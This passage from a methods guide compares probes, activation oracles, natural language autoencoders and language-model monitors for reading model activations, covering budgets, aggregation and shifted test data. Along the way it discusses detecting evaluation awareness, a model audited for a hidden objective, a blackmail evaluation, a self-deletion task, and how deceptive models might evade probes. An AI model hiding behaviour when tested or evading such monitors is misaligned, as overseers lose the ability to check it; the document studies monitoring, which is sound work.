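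The best layer varies with the method and the task. Tillman and Mossing's probes worked best at about 75% depth. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles did about equally well on ordinary classification anywhere from 25% to 75% depth, but they did worse on secret-keeping tasks at 75% than at 50%. For the model that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited for its hidden objective, descriptions from an NLA trained on a layer just before the midpoint mentioned flaws in the scoring system as a general phenomenon. Descriptions from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model didn't, although they often mentioned specific biases.

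Whether every method must use the same layer depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that one method extracts more from an activation than another, both must read the same activation. Each method can use its own best layer when the claim is that one is the better tool, provided that all of them choose from the same candidate layers on validation data. Comparing layers takes a lot of compute for NLAs, because each new layer usually requires training another NLA.

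### Combining judgements from many tokens

An NLA produces a description for every activation, so a researcher who wants one score per transcript needs a rule for combining the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an any-of-50 rule to detect whether Opus 4.6 represented a conversation as a test, but other rules are possible.

Suppose the grader flags 1% of descriptions from ordinary transcripts and 5% from transcripts in which the model represents the conversation as a test, and that the flags are independent. If *X* of *n* descriptions are flagged, each with probability *p*, then

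P(*X* ≥ 1) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

P(*X* ≥ 2) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

These rates give the following results:

| Rule | False positives | True positives | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token, flagged | 1% | 5% | 0.52 |
| At least 1 of 50 | 39% | 92% | 0.76 |
| At least 2 of 50 | 9% | 72% | 0.82 |
| At least 3 of 50 | 1% | 46% | 0.72 |
| Number flagged out of 50, used as a score | Depends on threshold | Depends on threshold | 0.88 |

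Every row with 50 tokens uses the same descriptions and grader, yet the AUC ranges from 0.72 to 0.88. Scoring by the number of flags works best because it keeps information that a yes/no rule discards. The exact values would differ with real flags, which are unlikely to be independent because neighbouring activations have much in common.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the 4% rate on ordinary coding transcripts as an approximate noise floor. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. However, the 4% figure comes from only two flagged transcripts and is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, so rates only slightly above 5% are weak evidence.

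Sampling can also miss a signal. In an evaluation of whether the model will resort to blackmail, the NLA measure was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model openly said it might be in a test. Such remarks took up only a small part of responses that ran to thousands of tokens. If a remark occupies 25 of 5,000 tokens, a sample of 50 has about a 22% chance of including any of it. Even descriptions of tokens right next to the remarks didn't mention a test, so sampling wasn't the only problem.

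For a fair comparison, a probe should score the same 50 tokens as the NLA, and the researcher should combine its scores by the same rule. A probe that scores every token and keeps the maximum has more chances to find a brief signal and to raise a false alarm. In actual use, the probe's ability to read every token may still be an advantage, since doing so is rarely practical with an NLA.

### Asking the question before taking the activation

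An oracle receives a question, while an ordinary probe reads activations that the model computed without one. Prompted probing reduces this difference. In the version that Tillman and Mossing, two OpenAI researchers, mostly used, the steps are:

1. Take a passage, such as "Bob punches Joe".
2. Append a question, such as whether the passage contains violence, and ask for "Yes" or "No".
3. Run the target model and store the activation at the last token, just before it would answer.
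4. Train a logistic regression on these activations and the labels.

Tillman and Mossing tested prompted probes on GPT-4o with four tasks: detecting harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Prompted probes outperformed ordinary last-token probes, especially with few labels, and were broadly the most data-efficient method. With enough labels, both kinds of probe could beat the model's own yes/no margin, and the advantage was particularly large for detecting false answers. They acknowledge that they put little work into the wording of the question and didn't let the model reason before answering, so the margin was probably a weaker baseline than it could have been.

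Putting the question after the passage worked almost as well as putting it both before and after, and it saves compute when there are several questions. For example, the model can process a 1,000-token passage once and then ten 40-token questions, for a total of 1,400 tokens. If each question also came before the passage, the model would have to process the passage ten times.

Prompted probing changes what a good score means, because the target model now computes an answer to a question about the passage. An ordinary probe tests whether the activations encoded violence when the model processed the passage, while a prompted probe tests whether the model can recognise violence when asked. Tillman and Mossing note that the prompt may elicit information that was previously only implicit in the weights. With plenty of labels, however, ordinary probes on sparse autoencoder features did about as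 well as prompted probes. Tillman and Mossing take this as a sign that such information may not have helped much on these tasks.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a similar issue with asking a model afterwards whether a transcript came from a test, because the model could combine clues that it hadn't combined when it wrote the response. They suspect that an NLA is less able to do this, since it gets only one activation. An activation oracle gets a question as well as activations, but the target model computed those activations before the question was asked, so any further reasoning happens in the oracle.

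A prompted probe reads a single activation, but the appended question's tokens can attend to the whole passage, so that activation may contain details missing from the passage's last activation. The prompted probe is therefore best compared with the model's yes/no margin from the same run, and with an oracle given either the full sequence or the same prompted activation. An oracle that reads only the passage's last activation is at a disadvantage.

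Tillman and Mossing warn that the added question could also trigger a deceptive target model to hide unsafe behaviour. A probe on the original activations requires no extra run, so it can't provide such a trigger.

### Plotting scores against volume

Since a single window size can favour any of the methods, researchers should plot each method's score against the number of activations, for example 1, 5, 20, 50 and the full sequence. They should retrain the probe for each window, end every window at the same position, and vary the number of layers in a separate plot. The first plot should also include a text-only baseline, run once on the tokens in the window and once on the full text.

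If an attention probe's curve is flat while the oracle's rises, the oracle may be combining positions in a way the probe can't, or it may be reconstructing the text. If both curves rise together, the information is probably spread over several positions, and a last-token probe would have been too weak a baseline. If the curves cross, the ranking holds only for a stated range of volumes.

A method may do badly when given a number of activations it wasn't trained on. Karvonen and colleagues mention this about their LatentQA results, because the original LatentQA model was trained only on full sequences, while their own oracles were trained on a mixture of single activations and longer runs. If the original model scores low with one activation, the cause could therefore be its training rather than a lack of information in that activation.

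## Matching labels, tuning and compute

Two methods that read the same activations can still differ in how much training data, tuning and compute they use. Researchers can't equalise all of these at once, so they have to equalise the ones that matter for their claim and report the rest.

### Four kinds of training resource

Task labels are examples labelled for the property under test. Labels from other tasks can train a method in a general skill, such as answering questions about activations. Unlabelled text supplies tokens to predict or activations to reconstruct. A method that reuses a language model also gains that model's pretraining knowledge.

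| Method | Task labels | Labels from other tasks | Unlabelled text | Pretraining knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or small nonlinear probe | Required | None | None | Only what the activations contain |
| Probe on sparse autoencoder features | Required | None | Often billions of tokens | Only what the activations contain |
| Logit lens | Optional | None | None | The output matrix |
| Tuned lens | Optional | None | Millions of tokens | The output matrix |
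| Patchscopes | Optional | None | None | A whole language model |
| Activation oracle | Optional | About 400,000 | About 600,000 examples | A whole language model |
| Natural language autoencoder | Optional | None, but a stronger model's summaries | Large amounts | Two copies of the target model |

"Optional" means that the method works without task labels, but a researcher may use some to choose a wording, a layer or a threshold. The figures for the oracle come from Karvonen and colleagues, who trained it on a million examples. Of these, 336,000 came from seven classification datasets and 64,000 were questions about system prompts. In the other 600,000, the oracle predicts nearby tokens, so the answers come from the text itself. Tillman and Mossing used a sparse autoencoder trained on 136 billion tokens of pretraining data and 7.7 billion tokens of conversations, and a count of labels would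 not include any of that data.

The table's columns overlap. One of the oracle's seven classification datasets supplied 48,000 examples of film reviews labelled by sentiment. In a new test of film-review sentiment, these are effectively task labels. A probe can also benefit from more pretraining than the table shows, because language models often write the probe's training examples. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on conversations written by four language models, one with 550 billion parameters.

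### Three ways to set the budget

These resources can't be measured on a single scale because their value depends on the task. For example, cutting the training set from 590 labeled examples to 80 lowered the AUC of Checkervarty's probes for high-stakes situations by 0.007 to 0.024, depending on which model wrote the examples. The same reduction lowered AUC by 0.076 to 0.208 for probes that detect whether a reply follows the user's instruction.

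One defensible design gives every method the same task labels. The researcher uses them to train and validate the probe, and to choose the wording of the oracle's prompt, set its threshold or fine-tune it further. This design suits a researcher deciding whether to use an oracle they already have, because it leaves the oracle's earlier training out of the budget. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* provides an example of unequal labels. Its probes overtook the best prompted monitor, a 70-billion-parameter model, after training on extra examples from the test sources. The paper acknowledges that it didn't fine-tune the language-model monitors on those examples.

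Another design compares methods at equal total cost by converting labels, compute and staff time into money. This suits a team that has neither a probe nor an oracle yet. The result depends on prices and on how many tasks the cost of training the oracle will be spread across.

The most informative design plots each method's score against the number of task labels. A method that uses no labels appears as a horizontal line, and the probe's curve crosses it at the number of labels the probe needs to match that method. Researchers then don't have to agree on one label budget in advance, and readers can look up the results for their own.

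### What label curves look like

Checkervarty trained linear probes on Gemma-3-27B-IT with 10 to 590 synthetic conversations, drawing eight samples for most sizes. The table shows the average AUC of probes trained on conversations that DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote from a prompt describing the test data.

| Property | 10 | 30 | 80 | 170 | 350 | 590 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation is high-stakes | 0.794 | 0.882 | 0.913 | 0.934 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
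| Reply is harmful to a person | 0.651 | 0.850 | 0.888 | 0.908 | 0.903 | 0.907 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 0.585 | 0.653 | 0.724 | 0.801 | 0.899 | 0.932 |

With 590 labeled examples, the instruction-following probe is slightly better than the high-stakes probe, but researchers who stopped at 80 would have concluded that instruction following is hard to read from activations. If a verbalizer reached an AUC of 0.90 on both properties without labels, a probe would need about 50 labeled examples to match it on high-stakes situations and about 350 on instruction following.

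To summarise each curve, Checkervarty fits

AUC(*n*) = *L* + (*U* − *L*) / (1 + (*n*/*m*)⁻ᵏ)

where *n* is the number of examples, *L* the starting level, *U* the level the curve approaches and *k* its steepness. At *n* = *m*, the probe has made half of its eventual gain. The median *m* was 22 for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, and 164 for instruction following.

Most of this difference comes from how well a probe trained on one kind of example works on others. Instruction following covers several distinct failures, such as refusing a harmless request or contradicting a supplied document. For all three properties, a probe needed only about 7 to 11 generated examples of one kind to achieve half of its gain on that kind. But when Checkervarty trained a probe on one kind and tested it on the others, the median AUC was 0.98 for high-stakes situations and 0.80 for instruction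 following. Two methods with the same number of labels therefore don't have equal data if one set covers more kinds of example.

Describing the test data when generating training examples can reduce the number of labels a probe needs by hundreds. When DeepSeek's prompt described only the concept, the instruction probe reached 0.789 with 590 examples. When the prompt also described the test data, the probe had passed 0.789 by 170 examples. If the probe's training data is generated with such a description, whoever writes an oracle's question should have it too.

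The horizontal axis also leaves out the separate labelled examples that Checkervarty used to decide when to stop training each probe. There were 290 for harmful replies, 404 for instruction following and 1,908 for high-stakes situations, so a point plotted at 10 examples may depend on nearly 2,000 labels. The fitted values of *m* are also rough, with intervals that span more than a factor of ten for a third of the curves. Most experiments used a single type of linear probe.

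The best type of probe can change with the number of labels, so researchers should repeat the selection at each number they test. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, probes on the mean activation did best on small training sets, while attention probes needed more data to reach their best scores.

### A handful of positive examples

Researchers usually plot label curves by reducing both classes together, but someone monitoring a model for rare misbehaviour may have thousands of ordinary examples and three bad ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested this case with 1 to 150 positive examples of spam or dishonest answers. Adding more negatives raised both the AUC and the recall at a 1% false positive rate. With one to ten positives, that recall rose by an average of 0.093 for spam emails and 0.034 for dishonest answers.

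These gains didn't clearly carry over to spam text messages. With one to ten positives, the extra negatives raised the AUC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 0.031. With 50 to 150 positives, both measures fell slightly. Adding negatives is therefore a good default when the test data resembles the training data, but it may make a probe more specific to the data it was trained on.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write new spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the positives this way raised the AUC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 on average, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Generating 10 or 20 times as many made the probes worse, perhaps because they started to learn the generator's style. Training on generated examples is another way for a probe to use a language model's pretraining, so a competing method should get the same examples.

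Several features of the study limit its use as a baseline. Spam is easy for current models to recognise, and Tyagi and Heimersheim tested only one layer per model. In the version with tuned settings, the plotted number of positives excludes the labels used for tuning. The researchers also kept only emails that the target model classified correctly when prompted. The prompted model's yes/no margin therefore has an AUC of 1 on these emails, so these curves can't show whether a probe does better than asking the model.

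### Oracles trained on the probe's own tasks

The standard comparison gives task labels to the probe but not to the oracle. Bauer and colleagues came closer to equal data by training oracles and linear probes on the same narrow tasks about chains of thought. The oracles matched the probes quite consistently but never significantly outperformed them.

The published evidence for this consists only of brief statements in the introduction, an appendix and a footnote, with no scores, label counts or probe settings. Readers can't check whether both methods had the same examples, how wide the margins of error were, or whether the probes were already so accurate that nothing could beat them. For their main experiments, by contrast, Bauer and colleagues report that every oracle trained on exactly 50 million tokens at matched learning rates, and they show results for individual runs.

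In a forum post about the same work, Bauer and colleagues add that narrow training didn't have much success, "probably due to limited training data". An oracle adjusts many more weights than a probe, so it may need more labels to train well. An oracle that ties with a probe when labels are few could therefore still beat it when there are more.

Even so, the oracle showed no clear advantage on tasks that a probe could learn directly, despite having a pretrained language model's knowledge and far more capacity. This is evidence against the common expectation that those would help. Training both methods on, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labels would show whether the oracle eventually outperforms the probe.

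### When an oracle pays for itself

Karvonen and colleagues needed 10 hours on one H100 processor to train their Qwen3-8B oracle on 65 million tokens, and 12 hours for the Gemma-2-9B one. To compare this with the compute needed for probes, one can make the following assumptions:

1. The processor carries out 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Ten hours are 36,000 seconds, so training takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations.
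2. Running an 8-billion-parameter model takes two operations per parameter for each token, or 1.6 × 10¹⁰.
3. A probe needs activations from 1,000 examples of 200 tokens each. That is 200,000 tokens, or 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations, and fitting the probe adds almost nothing.

Dividing the two totals gives

1.44 × 10¹⁹ / 3.2 × 10¹⁵ = 4,500

Training one oracle therefore uses as much compute as extracting activations for 4,500 probes. The assumed speed is probably too high for training. With LoRA, training takes roughly four operations per parameter per token, or 2.1 × 10¹⁸ operations for 65 million tokens, plus the compute needed to produce the activations. If training and extraction both ran equally far below the assumed speed, training one oracle would use as much compute as extracting activations for between 650 and 1,000 probes. On either figure, probes use much less compute unless there are hundreds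 of tasks.

Labelling costs change the comparison. At an assumed $2.50 per H100-hour, training the oracle costs $25 and extracting activations for one probe costs about half a cent. The label prices, $0.001 each from a language model and $0.50 each from a person, are also assumptions.

| Price per label | Cost of one probe with 1,000 labels | Break-even, oracle's own labels free | Break-even, oracle's own labels at the same price |
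|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.006 | 4,500 probes | 4,500 probes |
| $0.001 | $1.01 | 25 probes | 420 probes |
| $0.50 | $500 | Less than one probe | 400 probes |

The oracle costs less than the first probe if people have to label the probe's data and the oracle's own 400,000 labelled examples are free, as they more or less are for someone who reuses existing datasets. If the oracle's labels cost as much each as the probe's, the break-even point approaches 400 probes however expensive labels are, because the oracle uses 400 times as many labels as one probe.

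The number of labels per probe matters just as much. If a property needs only 80 examples, which was nearly true of high-stakes situations, the last figure rises from 400 probes to 5,000. If someone has already trained an oracle for the same target model, using it requires no further training.

These figures show when the methods' budgets are equal, but the methods may not work equally well at that point. If the oracle scores 0.75 on a task where a probe with 1,000 labels scores 0.95, its smaller budget may not matter. Checking either method's answers also requires labelled test examples, so using an oracle doesn't eliminate labelling.

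### Equal tuning

A trial is any combination of settings that a researcher scores before choosing which to use. For a probe, this could be a penalty strength and a layer. For a verbalizer, the wording of the question also counts as a setting, because it can affect the result as much as a training setting can. According to Bauer and colleagues' forum post, changing "sycophantic" to "somewhat sycophantic" in the question can easily move an oracle's accuracy by 20 percentage points. A researcher who tries ten questions and one penalty strength has given the oracle ten trials and the probe one.

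Training settings can matter even more. Karvonen and colleagues tried six learning rates on Gemma-2-9B. On inferring the user's gender, an oracle trained only on LatentQA scored 91% at the best rate and 65% at the second best. An oracle trained on the full mixture was much less sensitive to the learning rate. If each oracle had been trained at only one rate, the benefit of the full mixture could have looked far larger than it was.

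Unequal tuning can also put a verbalizer at a disadvantage. Karvonen and colleagues compared their oracle with another method for finding what fine-tuning had changed in a model. The other method needed about 100 rollouts to tune the strength of its intervention, while the oracle answered one fixed question. Both averaged 2 out of 5, so the scores slightly understate the oracle's performance relative to the effort each method required.

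Giving each method the same number of tuning trials, say 50, is simple when each trial takes little compute. But 50 full training runs for an 8-billion-parameter oracle would take 500 processor-hours, compared with minutes for 50 probes. One solution is to fix the oracle's training settings using other tasks, then match the number of trials only for choices made for the task under test, such as layer, wording and threshold. The report should state the compute used for the earlier tuning separately.

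Researchers should also make these choices for every method on the same labelled examples, which count towards the label budget. With 40 labels, they can choose a probe's penalty by cross-validation and then train the probe on all 40. For an oracle that needs no training, they can use all 40 to choose between wordings. Setting aside another 500 labelled examples to tune only one method would make the label count misleading.

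*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* tuned its probes and tried various prompt templates for each language-model baseline, but notes that a more thorough search might change the relative rankings. The scores of its fine-tuned monitors also varied considerably between training runs, so a single run would have been a poor basis for choosing settings.

### The cost of each answer

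Training happens once, but a monitor may have to process millions of transcripts. These are approximate costs for a transcript of 1,000 tokens and an 8-billion-parameter model with 4,096-dimensional activations, assuming that the activations are already available:

| Method | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe at every token | 1,000 × 2 × 4,096 | 8 million |
| Oracle's yes/no margin, with a 100-token prompt | 100 × 16 billion | 1.6 trillion |
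| One NLA description of 500 tokens | 500 × 16 billion | 8 trillion |
| 50 NLA descriptions | 50 × 8 trillion | 400 trillion |

The probe uses about 200,000 times less compute than the oracle and a million times less than generating a single NLA description. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* also reports that probes use about a million times less compute than language-model monitors.

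This advantage exists only if the target model is running anyway and the probe can read its activations at the same time. If someone has only a stored transcript, recomputing the activations takes 1,000 × 16 billion operations, or 16 trillion, about as many as the same model would need to read the transcript and answer a question. When the target model is much larger than the monitor, recomputing activations for the probe can take more compute than running the monitor.

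Combining a probe with a language model may work better than using either alone with the same inference compute. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* used a probe to score every conversation, passed those with scores closest to the median to a language model, and averaged the two scores for those conversations. Passing a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model only the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain worked as well as passing it all of them. At a strict threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes cases, the best probe alone caught 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model.

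### General methods and specialised probes

A general method is easiest to justify when the questions keep changing, because every new probe needs its own labels. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* also warns that developers may miss risks they didn't think to train a probe for.

Oracles may also improve without more labels. Karvonen and colleagues held the training set at 400,000 examples and replaced 60% of the labelled examples with examples of predicting nearby tokens. The oracle improved on most tests, but its answers are still often wrong and it isn't trained to express uncertainty.

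Engels, a research scientist on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues that a language model is usually a better choice than a probe for classification. He lists four exceptions. Probes add little compute when the activations are already available. They may help when the model's own answers can't be trusted, for example about deception. Their training examples can convey a distinction that is hard to put into a prompt. They can also be better calibrated if the model encodes the relevant information but its output doesn't accurately reflect its confidence.

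A probe is therefore the natural choice for checking a fixed property on every token of heavy traffic, once labels are available. An oracle can be worth using for a one-off investigation with dozens of questions and no labels, even if it scores lower on each question. An investigator can also use the oracle to find a property worth monitoring, then label examples of it and train a probe to monitor it.

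## Testing on shifted data and measuring uncertainty

Even on matched budgets, a method can score well by using a cue that exists only in its training data. Testing on data from a different source exposes this problem. A small lead over another method can also be noise, which statistical tests help identify.

### Cues that disappear on new data

Suppose 90% of the sycophantic replies in a dataset open with praise, compared with 10% of the other replies. A probe that detects only opening praise is right 90% of the time on test examples from the same dataset. On data from a new source, where half the replies in each class open with praise, it's right 50% of the time. Testing only on the original dataset wouldn't show this drop, because opening praise predicts sycophancy there.

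A shifted test set changes such cues while keeping the meaning of the label the same. One way to build it is as follows:

1. Choose a source that differs in topic, format or author, and label it by the same rule as the original data.
2. Balance obvious cues, such as length, between the two classes.
3. Train and tune every method on the original source, including its threshold.
4. Freeze all settings, then run each method once on test examples from both sources.

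Freezing the threshold matters because a change of source can shift all the scores together. Suppose a probe's scores average 2 for positives and 0 for negatives, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. A threshold of 1 correctly classifies 84% of each class. If a new source raises every score by 1.5, the same threshold correctly classifies 99% of positives but only 31% of negatives. The AUC stays at 0.92 because the ranking hasn't changed. Resetting the threshold on the new data would hide this failure, which anyone without labels from that source would run into. Researchers should therefore report both the AUC and a score at the frozen threshold.

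### Nine tasks on chains of thought

In *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) released nine tasks for methods that analyse chains of thought (CoT). Most of the tasks use Qwen3-32B, and one uses Gemma 3 27B.

| What a method must predict | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model will stop reasoning within 100 tokens | Maths puzzles | Training on other subjects, testing on maths |
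| Whether Gemma will delete itself in its next reply | Maths and logic puzzles | Training on other subjects, testing on puzzles |
| Whether the reasoning will raise or lower the confidence the model reports later | Ethical dilemmas | Maths puzzles |
| Whether the model agreed only because the user stated a preference | Moral dilemmas from Reddit | Sarcasm on Reddit |
| Whether the model followed a hint attributed to a Stanford professor | Moral dilemmas and exam questions | Physical common sense |
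| Whether the answer is unusual for that question | Mostly moral dilemmas | Physical common sense |
| Whether the reasoning is unusually long or short for that prompt | Maths puzzles | Chemistry questions |
| How undecided the model is partway through its reasoning | Mostly science questions | Four other sets of questions |
| Which earlier sentences to keep so that the model's predictions change least | Questions from seven datasets | No separate set |

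In the self-deletion task, the prompt tells Gemma that it can shut itself down with a command if it gets frustrated, and the user keeps telling it that its answer is wrong.

For several tasks, one sampled continuation would give a poor label. If a model stops reasoning soon in 60% of its continuations, a label based on one continuation is "no" 40% of the time, and even a method given the exact probability couldn't predict when. For the stopping task, Ivanova and colleagues sampled 50 continuations of each partial chain of thought. They labelled a partial chain positive if the reasoning ended 20 to 60 tokens later in at least 45 continuations, and negative if it continued for more than 200 tokens in at least 45. They discarded the rest, so the test measures performance on clear cases. The training labels took less compute because they came from the distance to the end of a single completed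 chain.

Longer chains of thought are more likely to be near their end. To stop methods from exploiting this, the researchers balanced the two classes within every 500-token length range and for every prompt. They did this only in the validation and test sets, so a probe could still learn to use length in training, but doing so would not help it on the test. For self-deletion, they matched the number of turns and the length of Gemma's last message.

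In an early version of the hint task, some hints pointed to wrong answers, and language-model monitors reached AUCs above 0.96, often just by checking whether the answer was correct. To control for this, the final version uses only hints that point to the correct answer.

### What the methods scored

The testbed compares linear, attention and sparse autoencoder probes with a word-frequency classifier and four versions of a GPT-5.2 monitor. The monitors read the reasoning and give either a yes/no verdict or a rating from 0 to 100, with or without a handful of labelled examples. For the seven main tasks, the score is

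g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The probe with the moving scores would get 0.84 × 0.84 = 0.71 on the original source and 0.99 × 0.31 = 0.31 on the new one. Guessing by coin flip gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and always answering "yes" gives 1 × 0 = 0. A score below 0.25 can therefore come from a badly placed threshold as well as from a poor ranking. (For the two tasks about user preferences and hints, Ivanova and colleagues adjust the true positive rate, since a model sometimes gives the suggested answer without any suggestion.)

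The best method other than a language model beat the best monitor on six of the nine tasks. The lead was largest on predicting the end of reasoning, where all three kinds of probe had AUCs above 0.90 under shift and every monitor scored below chance. Much of the monitors' problem was a bias towards "yes". Under shift, the rating monitors predicted that reasoning would end soon for 93% of the examples, but it did for only half. A method that predicts "yes" this often can't score above 0.14 on a balanced test, however well it ranks the examples. The monitors also ranked examples poorly, with AUCs of 0.60 to 0.62 on the original data. The test has only 58 examples, so an AUC of 0.90 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.82 to 0.98, which is still far above the monitors' AUCs.

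On self-deletion, the linear and sparse autoencoder probes clearly had the best g-mean², but the rating monitors had similar AUCs to the probes. The gap in g-mean² came from the thresholds, which the researchers had set on validation sets of 32 and 52 examples.

On the hint task, the shift changed the ranking of the methods. On the original data, the monitors scored highest (0.77), ahead of the linear probe (0.66), the word-frequency classifier (0.65), the sparse autoencoder probe (0.63) and the attention probe (0.60). Under shift, the attention probe scored highest (0.67), while the zero-shot monitor fell to 0.46 and the word-frequency classifier to 0.40. The size of the shift is unclear because the post describes the original data as exam questions in one place and as moral dilemmas in another.

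A monitor with labelled examples scored 0.825 at detecting agreement caused by a user's preference, and the linear probe scored 0.809. Both fell to about chance on sarcasm, and the word-frequency classifier's score fell the least. AUCs fell less than these scores, which again suggests that the thresholds didn't transfer.

The other main tasks were hard for every method. On predicting reported confidence, none exceeded 0.48 even on the original data, and all were near chance under shift. On unusual answers, the word-frequency classifier was at chance on both the original data (0.246) and the shifted data (0.241), though Ivanova and colleagues call it the most stable method because it kept 98% of its score. Monitors did best on unusual lengths, probably because a language model can estimate how long the reasoning for a given prompt would normally be. The attention probe was about as good as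 the stronger monitors on that task.

For the model's indecision, the target is a number, the entropy of its answer probabilities, and the measure is

R² = 1 − mean squared error / variance

The attention probe reached an R² of 0.42, the zero-shot monitor 0.25 and the word-frequency classifier 0.15, while the other two probes were below zero. Under shift, every method's median was negative. The predictions could still contain some information about entropy, because a constant offset alone can make R² negative. If predictions are perfect except for being 0.2 too high, and the true values have a variance of 0.01, then R² = 1 − 0.04 / 0.01 = −3. An error of this kind is plausible because the average entropy ranged from 0.03 to 0.45 across the four shifted sets. A rank correlation would show whether the predictions still followed the order of the true values.

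The sentence-selection task uses other methods instead of probes, so it doesn't show how well probes work. Selecting sentences by the model's attention weights best preserved its predictions for the next sentence, but no method was particularly good.

### Changes in the workshop versions

*When "Just Read the Chain of Thought" Fails*, the earlier five-task version of the paper, stressed that methods trained on task data did well and that standard monitors generalised poorly. The later nine-task version, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, adds human reviewers, monitors with optimised prompts, and a language-model agent with interpretability tools. It concludes that no method is best on every task, since narrow classifiers, the agent and the monitors each win on some. Humans and optimised monitors often did no better than chance.

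The later version also combines all the methods into an ensemble, using the original data for selection and the shifted data only for scoring. This ensemble beat the human reviewers on six of seven tasks. The earlier result of six of nine came from a different comparison, between trained classifiers and monitors.

### What was unequal in the testbed

The methods' budgets differed most in the number of labels. To predict the end of reasoning, the probes and the word-frequency classifier trained on 46,160 labeled examples, while the monitors got a handful or none. Ivanova and colleagues say that this gives the probes a natural advantage and that their results don't show that probes are better than language models for monitoring.

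Tuning was also unequal. The researchers ran 50 trials of different settings for each probe, then picked the best of 99 thresholds. The monitors had several rounds of prompt changes, all with GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning effort. The later version optimised the prompts, which reduces the inequality in tuning but not the one in labels.

The probes read different amounts of activation data. The attention probe read nearly the whole sequence, and the sparse autoencoder probe took each feature's maximum over all tokens. The linear probe is listed as reading the last token, although its search also covered ways of combining tokens. The attention probe's lead on entropy could therefore come from reading more positions or from weighting them better.

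For the tasks on stopping and self-deletion, changing the source also changed the variety of the training data. The original self-deletion data came from 31 puzzles and the shifted data from 772 prompts. Some methods did better after training on the shifted data, which Ivanova and colleagues attribute to its diversity. These two tasks therefore don't isolate the effect of moving to an unfamiliar subject.

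Much of the probes' lead over the monitors may come from training on labelled examples rather than from reading activations. The word-frequency classifier is also trained on labelled examples, but it reads no activations and has no pretraining. Under shift, it and the attention probe were the two methods that performed significantly above chance over the seven main tasks. The classifier also finds some of the necessary information in the reasoning text, so the monitors' failures don't show that the text lacks it. A language model fine-tuned on the same labels would be a fairer comparison for the probes.

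The best evidence in the testbed that activations helped comes from the shifted hint task, where the attention probe scored 0.67 and the word-frequency classifier scored 0.40. But in that task every response to a question has the same label, because the label depends on how often the hint changed the model's answer to that question. A probe could therefore succeed by recognising questions on which the model is unsure. The preference task has the same weakness, and a baseline that used only the model's answer entropy reached an AUC of 0.83 on the shifted data, competitive with the best methods.

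### Unseen combinations of familiar concepts

A test can also be out-of-distribution when all its concepts appeared in training, but not in the same combination. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* tests this with synthetic activations. Its simplest case has three concepts. Concept 1 appears with concept 2 in training, and concept 2 with concept 3, but concepts 1 and 3 appear together only in the test. The label depends only on concept 1.

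A small example shows how a probe can fail. Let the three concepts add (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.8, −0.6) to a two-dimensional activation:

| Concepts present | Activation | Correct label | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (training) | (1, 1) | Positive | 1.8 |
| 2 and 3 (training) | (−0.8, 0.4) | Negative | −1.8 |
| 1 and 3 (test) | (0.2, −0.6) | Positive | −0.6 |

The probe is a difference in means with its threshold halfway between the two training activations. It misclassifies the new combination because concept 3 occurred only in negative examples. A probe that used only the first coordinate would classify all three cases correctly, but the training data gives no reason to prefer it.

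The paper proposes sparse coding, which searches separately for the concepts in each activation. This search can find that concepts 1 and 3 add up to exactly (0.2, −0.6). In the experiments with up to 500 concepts, the linear probe's accuracy on unseen combinations was 0.83. Sparse coding reached 0.92 when it learned the concepts' directions from data, and about 0.97 when it was given the true directions. With many more concepts, the version that learned the directions was less accurate than the linear probe.

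The paper also compares how many dimensions linear and nonlinear recovery need in theory. For a million concepts with 100 active at a time, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, while many models have around 4,000. The two estimates leave out unknown constants, so they show how the requirements grow rather than what a particular model needs. They also apply to recovering every concept, whereas a probe has to recover only one.

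The cause of the sparse autoencoders' failure is less settled. The abstract of *Stop Probing, Start Coding* in the conference proceedings attributes it to their fixed encoder and reports that solving for each activation separately helps, even with the autoencoder's learned directions. The corrected full text reports that this doesn't close the gap and attributes the failure to the learned directions instead. Both versions report that linear probes can fail.

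Nobody has yet shown this failure on a real language model with known combinations held out. The paper's tests on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B are in-distribution, because no public benchmark withholds combinations of concepts in natural text. Researchers could run a modest version of this test, for example by training a deception probe on honest and deceptive emails and on honest code reviews, then testing it on deceptive code reviews.

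### Comparing two methods on the same items

Suppose two methods classify the same 200 examples. Both are right on 140 and both wrong on 34. Method A alone is right on 18, and method B alone on 8, so their accuracies are 0.79 and 0.74. Only the 26 examples on which they disagree can show which is better. If the methods were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin flip. The exact two-sided McNemar test calculates how often 26 flips would split at least as unevenly as 18 to 8:

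*p* = 2 × Σₖ₌₀⁸ C(26, *k*) / 2²⁶ ≈ 0.076

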